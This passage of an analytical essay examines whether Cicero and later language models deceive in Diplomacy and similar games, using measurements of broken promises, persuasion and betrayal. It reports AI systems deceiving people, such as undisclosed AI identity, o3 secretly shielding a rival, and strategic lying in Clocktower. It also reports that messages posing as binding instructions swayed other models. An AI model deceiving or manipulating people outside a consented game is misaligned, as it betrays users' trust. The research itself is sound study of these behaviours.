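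The figures for broken commitments are evidence against calling Cicero an "expert liar", but they are rough. Only about half of the messages the detector flagged were real cases (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71% of the real cases in the sample the researchers checked. It flagged 53 messages from Cicero to humans and 35 between humans, so a modest difference in error rates could change the comparison. It also missed general pledges of alliance and agreements reached over a long exchange, and it would not count a strategic silence or a false excuse.

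Cicero also sent far more messages than the humans did, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. Counted per player instead, and including messages to both humans and other copies of Cicero, the flagged cases average about 1.3 broken commitments per game for Cicero and about 1.4 for a human. By this measure, Cicero was roughly as unreliable as the people it played against.

Players nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions are poor evidence that it lied, because humans marked 45 of their own messages to other humans as lies and the recipients correctly identified only five. By the end of a game, players could also usually tell which opponents were machines, so they may have suspected Cicero because it was a machine or because some of its messages made no sense. Players also lied to Cicero more often. They marked 273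 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5%, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

Better detectors would need to consider what a speaker stands to gain. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes one that warns people about deceptive offers. It estimates these gains with Cicero's own value function, the part of the planner that predicts scores. The detector converts a proposal into moves, estimates what would happen if the two players acted differently, and passes the results to a classifier along with the dialogue.

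### How much its words achieved

Cicero and humans each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but Cicero succeeded with humans about half as often. The detector was more reliable here, with a precision of 0.81. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, said Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and attributed its success to knowing which moves to make. He also called its messages "garbage" that repeated things earlier players had said and did not reflect what it was doing. His claim that the messages did not reflect Cicero's actions is hard to reconcile with its low rate of broken commitments, unless most of them were too vague to commit it to anything.

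Part of the gap may exist because players knew machines were taking part, and people who distrust a speaker are harder to persuade. Players in the anonymous 2022 games had no such warning, yet Cicero still coordinated fewer supports with other players than humans did, so disclosure is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero to see whether language helped it win. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three talked freely in 60 games, exchanged only messages about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the remaining 60. Messages about game actions had the largest estimated effect, adding 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

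This is good evidence that language did little for Cicero among its own copies. It is weaker evidence about people, because a copy of Cicero is a poor test of persuasion. Bakhtin and colleagues had already found that talking more to Cicero had a negligible effect on results. The 10.9% success rate with humans is more informative, and shows that Cicero could change people's plans, though less reliably than another person could.

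### Which charge holds

The most recent assessment, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), rates how dangerous Cicero's deception was as research. It proposes four risk levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A project is scored on the number of ethical principles it could compromise, the severity, reversibility and scale of the possible harm, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The highest score sets the level. Cicero scored two on all five criteria, which puts it at the second level, moderate risk. The harm stayed within a recreational game, but others could adapt the method of generating messages from hidden plans for use elsewhere.

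Research at this level would call for isolated code repositories and access controls, whereas Meta had released Cicero's code publicly. But Starace and colleagues concede that their framework would not have flagged the project in advance, because Cicero's designers neither sought nor expected deception.

They use a functional definition from Ward and colleagues, under which a system deceives if it causes someone to accept a claim that it does not act on as true. They locate the deception in the value-based filter, which they say let cooperative messages through while Cicero carried out a contradictory plan. That overstates the filter's role, since the remaining messages were still conditioned on Cicero's actual plan. A message can hide a planned attack by not mentioning it, without contradicting the plan.

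If lying means announcing a plan one does not hold, Cicero's design largely prevented it from lying, apart from the language model's errors. The North Sea promise remains uncertain because the transcript does not show what Cicero planned when it sent each message. If breaking a promise counts as lying, Cicero lied, though human players broke promises about as often per game. Park and colleagues' definition requires a regular pattern of creating useful false beliefs, and the best evidence for one is Zijlstra's account of the repeated excuse. Park and colleagues go too far in calling Cicero an expert, since it persuaded people half as often as other humans did.

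The functional definition also covers Cicero's identity, where the facts are clearest. Cicero's opponents in 2022 thought it was a person, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them it was an AI.

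## From Cicero's code to general language models that play Diplomacy

Meta put Cicero's code on GitHub for anyone to download, and Bakhtin and colleagues put the data behind their figures and tables on Zenodo, a public archive. People who wanted the trained model had to request access, according to Meta AI's project web page, *AI GAMEPLAY*. The code came with transcripts of Cicero's games, but these include only conversations with players who had agreed to publication. Meta did not release the human games it had used to train the language model.

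Three licences cover the released material. *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the documentation for the code, puts most of it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, even commercially. The trained parameters, or weights, are under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. One folder, with tools for displaying games and connecting agents to webDiplomacy, is under a version of the stricter AGPL licence. Development has since stopped, and *Diplomacy Cicero* (2025), a catalogue entry for a copy of the code, describes the project as archived and read-only. The GitHub group ALLAN-DIP maintained an adapted version and archived it in March 2026.

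Outsiders can't repeat the first stage of Cicero's training because they don't have the human games, and according to the documentation, the scripts for that stage are of limited use. Outsiders can rerun the self-play stage from the released models, though the sample command uses 256 graphics processors.

Meta's position on the human games was less strict than the paper suggested. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in their supplement that only the authors could use the messages, solely for this research, and that Meta would not release them publicly. Yet Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022), which opened a week before Cicero's announcement, promised accepted applicants more than 40,000 games with nearly 13 million messages. Only universities and non-profit organisations could apply, and the suggested topics included AI safety and alignment. It is unclear who received the data. At least one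 group later obtained human games another way. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 games licensed from webDiplomacy's administrator. Daniel Fried co-wrote both that paper and the Cicero paper.

### Cicero as an opponent and a yardstick

The released models allowed other researchers to run new games between Cicero and people, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* did. ALLAN-DIP's version also has an advisor mode, in which Cicero suggests messages and moves to a human player and predicts what opponents will do.

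Other teams built new Diplomacy agents around language models and compared them with Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) mentions Richelieu (2024), which improves through self-play, and DipLLM (2025), which relies on a small amount of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. Both still need training on Diplomacy, and Duffy and colleagues wanted to find out how well a general model could play without any.

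### Seven language models at one board

The harness builds on an open-source Diplomacy engine from 2020. Each turn, it gives the model a written description of the board and a short analysis of every unit, including its neighbours, the nearest enemy units and the shortest path to each supply centre it might take. The model also receives earlier orders, its own private diary and its current ratings of the other players, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The prompt lists every legal move. If the model answers too late or gives an invalid order, the software prompts it again and eventually makes the unit hold.

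For the main comparison, each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The players had three rounds of negotiation per turn, and the games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

years survived + supply centres held + years left if the model won early

If the years count from 1900, as the published scores imply, a France that survived to 1925 with 16 centres would score 41.

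OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6. The smallest model in the published ranking, with 12 billion parameters, averaged 29.4. Larger models generally did better, though a Llama model with 70 billion parameters beat a Qwen model with 235 billion. The leaders' margins of error were around three points, so the order of the top six is uncertain. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, even though the models were given the legal moves.

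These scores measure how well a model exploits one fairly weak opponent from one of seven starting positions, France. Six identical opponents may also share a weakness that a mixed group would not have. The design did make the test cheap, at between $15 and $250 per model for 20 games.

Duffy and colleagues noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even after it had built a large army, while Kimi-K2 did not. They suspected that o3's alliances limited its score by making it less likely to take allies' territory, so they ran the same games without conversation. Without conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally strong (p = 0.021). With conversation, the gap was 0.65 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.79).

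The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. A rough calculation from the two p-values suggests that the change from 0.65 to 3.1 could be due to chance. Talk may also have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hindered o3. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would need to vary how many promises o3 makes while leaving it free to talk.

Changes to the prompt had a much larger effect. General models tended to leave their units where they were, which rarely gains anything in Diplomacy. With the original prompt, Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters, held its position in 58.9% of orders. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, each time urging the model more strongly to attack, and the share fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one. The researchers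 kept the original prompt for the main comparison to avoid steering the models, so its scores reflect play with little guidance, and the models' best play may be considerably stronger.

### Which models betrayed their allies

Before the paper appeared, Alex Duffy had launched the project for a general audience through the media company Every. Its article *AI Diplomacy* introduced 18 models and reported that the most successful had learned to lie and betray. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) gave examples. In one game, o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, then won the game. Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. The makers wrote in a launch note on *AI Diplomacy*'s Product Hunt page that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone".

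These stories come from games that the makers chose to highlight, without counts of how often the models behaved this way. The later paper gives the story about Claude a little support, because every model except Claude 4 Opus came to rate the other players as enemies as it gained supply centres. But Duffy and colleagues did not include o3 or any Claude model when they measured broken promises.

They examined eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and a second copy checked them against the orders that followed. The table shows the share of promises broken.

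| Model | Staying neutral | Non-aggression | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The average rate of broken promises ran from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues read the pattern as a sign that the models understood strategic costs, because they kept the promises that limited them least. But incompetence could explain much of it. General models get support orders wrong more often than any other kind, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. If a model promised support and then wrote an invalid order, the judge would treat that as a broken promise even if the model had meant to keep it. Breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes an actual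 attack, so the two left-hand columns are better evidence of betrayal. In those columns, Kimi-K2 was clearly less reliable than Gemini.

The judging was also fairly rough, as repeated runs of the judge agreed 84% of the time in a check on 50 messages. The rates are shares of promises, so they can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages.

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion by replaying a single turn many times. Turkey, surrounded by six enemies in 1920, had one round of negotiation to improve its standing. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which persuasion method to use and ran 20 trials of each method, with Mistral-Small playing everyone else. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy, though even lies succeeded only about 11% of the time. Messages posing as binding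 instructions also worked, but this reflects a general weakness of language models more than skill at diplomacy.

The success of apologies recalls Cicero's habit of making excuses for messages it had supposedly missed. But Mistral-Small was the only model targeted, and an apology counted as successful if the model changed its rating of Turkey, whether or not it then stopped attacking.

### How people negotiate, and how models differ

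Most of these experiments had no human players. Li and colleagues used their 4,000 human games to study what good negotiators say. They used a language model to sort messages into eight tactics, such as discussing concrete moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. All eight correlated positively with gaining supply centres in the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20.

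Some of this reflects how much players wrote. When Li and colleagues accounted for the volume of messages, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while reassurance and sharing information were associated with losses. Losing players may need to reassure their allies more, so reassurance did not necessarily cause the losses. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly at five or six centres.

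The researchers then asked three small language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to write the next reply in 1,000 human conversations. All three offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who had gained ground brought the models' style closer to that of people. None of the models played a game, so the study doesn't show whether sounding more human would have improved their results. Their small size also makes them a poor guide to the best systems of 2025, let alone those of late 2026.

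In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people play against AI models. They thought Diplomacy rewards planning too heavily to be a good test of cooperation, so they designed a simpler game based on Risk. Four players, each with a secret goal, compete for 12 territories and can make non-binding private deals. Forty students and staff at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three AI opponents.

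The humans won 41.5% of their games. A mixed group of AI agents won 22.0% from the same starting positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, which is not significantly different from the humans' rate. The humans bargained harder than the models, walking away from more negotiations, making more counteroffers and rarely promising troops to an opponent.

A Diplomacy player can keep its agreements while misleading others about its goals. O'Neill and colleagues judged from the models' private reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. Yet Gemini kept 77.7% of its agreements, while the humans kept 65.4%. Critics of Cicero mostly looked for broken promises, a measure that would have made Gemini look more trustworthy than the humans. The researchers couldn't measure how often the humans deceived others because they had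 no access to their private thoughts.

Negotiation mattered in this game. When the researchers stopped an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. When they told it to deceive where necessary, the rate rose to 32.7%, and prompts to bargain harder or seek more support from opponents each raised it to 30.9%. Cicero's messages had made little measurable difference to its results, but it was strong at planning, which the game rewards.

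### Games in which lying is the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, tested newer models on Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Mafia. A hidden evil team tries to kill the other players before they identify and execute its leader, the Demon. In each of Patel's 386 games, copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On this rating scale from chess, a gap of that size means the higher-rated model would win about 92% of games between the two.

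Cicero weighed a message only by its effect on the current turn, but in one game Astra's team gave up a player to gain trust that it would use days later in play. Astra's Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and won.

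Lying is easier to study in Clocktower than in Diplomacy, but harder to interpret. The rules assign each player to a side, and the evil team can't win without lying, so the games show little about when a model would choose to deceive. The rating also appears to combine skill at lying with skill at catching liars. The models played only against each other, as they did in *Agent Island*, a contest of cooperation and persuasion in which GPT-5.5 led 49 models over 999 games.

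Deception outside games differs from deception within them because the person deceived hasn't agreed to play. Cicero's planner dealt only in Diplomacy orders, so its falsehoods could do little worse than make someone lose a game, whereas a general model can deceive anyone its tools allow it to reach. The Claude models' peaceful play in Every's games is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

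### Where the hand-built structure went

General models now play Diplomacy without Cicero's planner, intents or filters, which counts against Marcus and Davis's view that such a task calls for a highly structured system. Human design still matters, but much of it has moved from the agent into the harness. Duffy and colleagues' software works out shortest paths, lists legal moves and corrects faulty replies, and their prompts supply the basic strategic advice that a beginner would get from a friend.

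However, the same harness worked with more than a dozen models, and a stronger model could use it without any new parts. The smaller models gained the most from better prompts. This is roughly what Gwern predicted in 2022.

Marcus and Davis doubted that Cicero could cope with a new map without retraining almost from scratch. A general language model can at least play on one. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) describes 61 games of a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with 27 supply centres and Claude Opus 4.6 in all seven seats. Because every player was the same model, the games don't show how well it played.

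Chan's results suggest that small changes to a prompt can have effects in unexpected places. Chan altered the instructions of only one player, the weakest state, and different rivals won. Qin won five games out of ten when that player consulted Tarot cards and none when it consulted the I Ching. But the players carried memories from one game to the next, so the ten games in each set were not independent, and an early accident could have shaped the later ones.

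In December 2022, Adam Lerer predicted that within two to three years an agent would be able to learn any game from its rules. This work fits his forecast fairly well. By mid-2025, general models were completing full games of Diplomacy without the separate planner he had assumed they would need. People still had to write the software that presented the game to the models, so they had not quite learned it from the rules alone.

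None of these experiments matched a general model against Cicero or against human Diplomacy players. O'Neill and colleagues came closest, but they simplified the game to reduce the planning that was Cicero's main strength. A direct match looks technically possible, since ALLAN-DIP's version of the code lets Cicero join a game on an outside server. To repeat the conditions of 2022, a general model would also have to negotiate with six strangers in five minutes per turn. Some of Every's games between language models lasted 36 hours.
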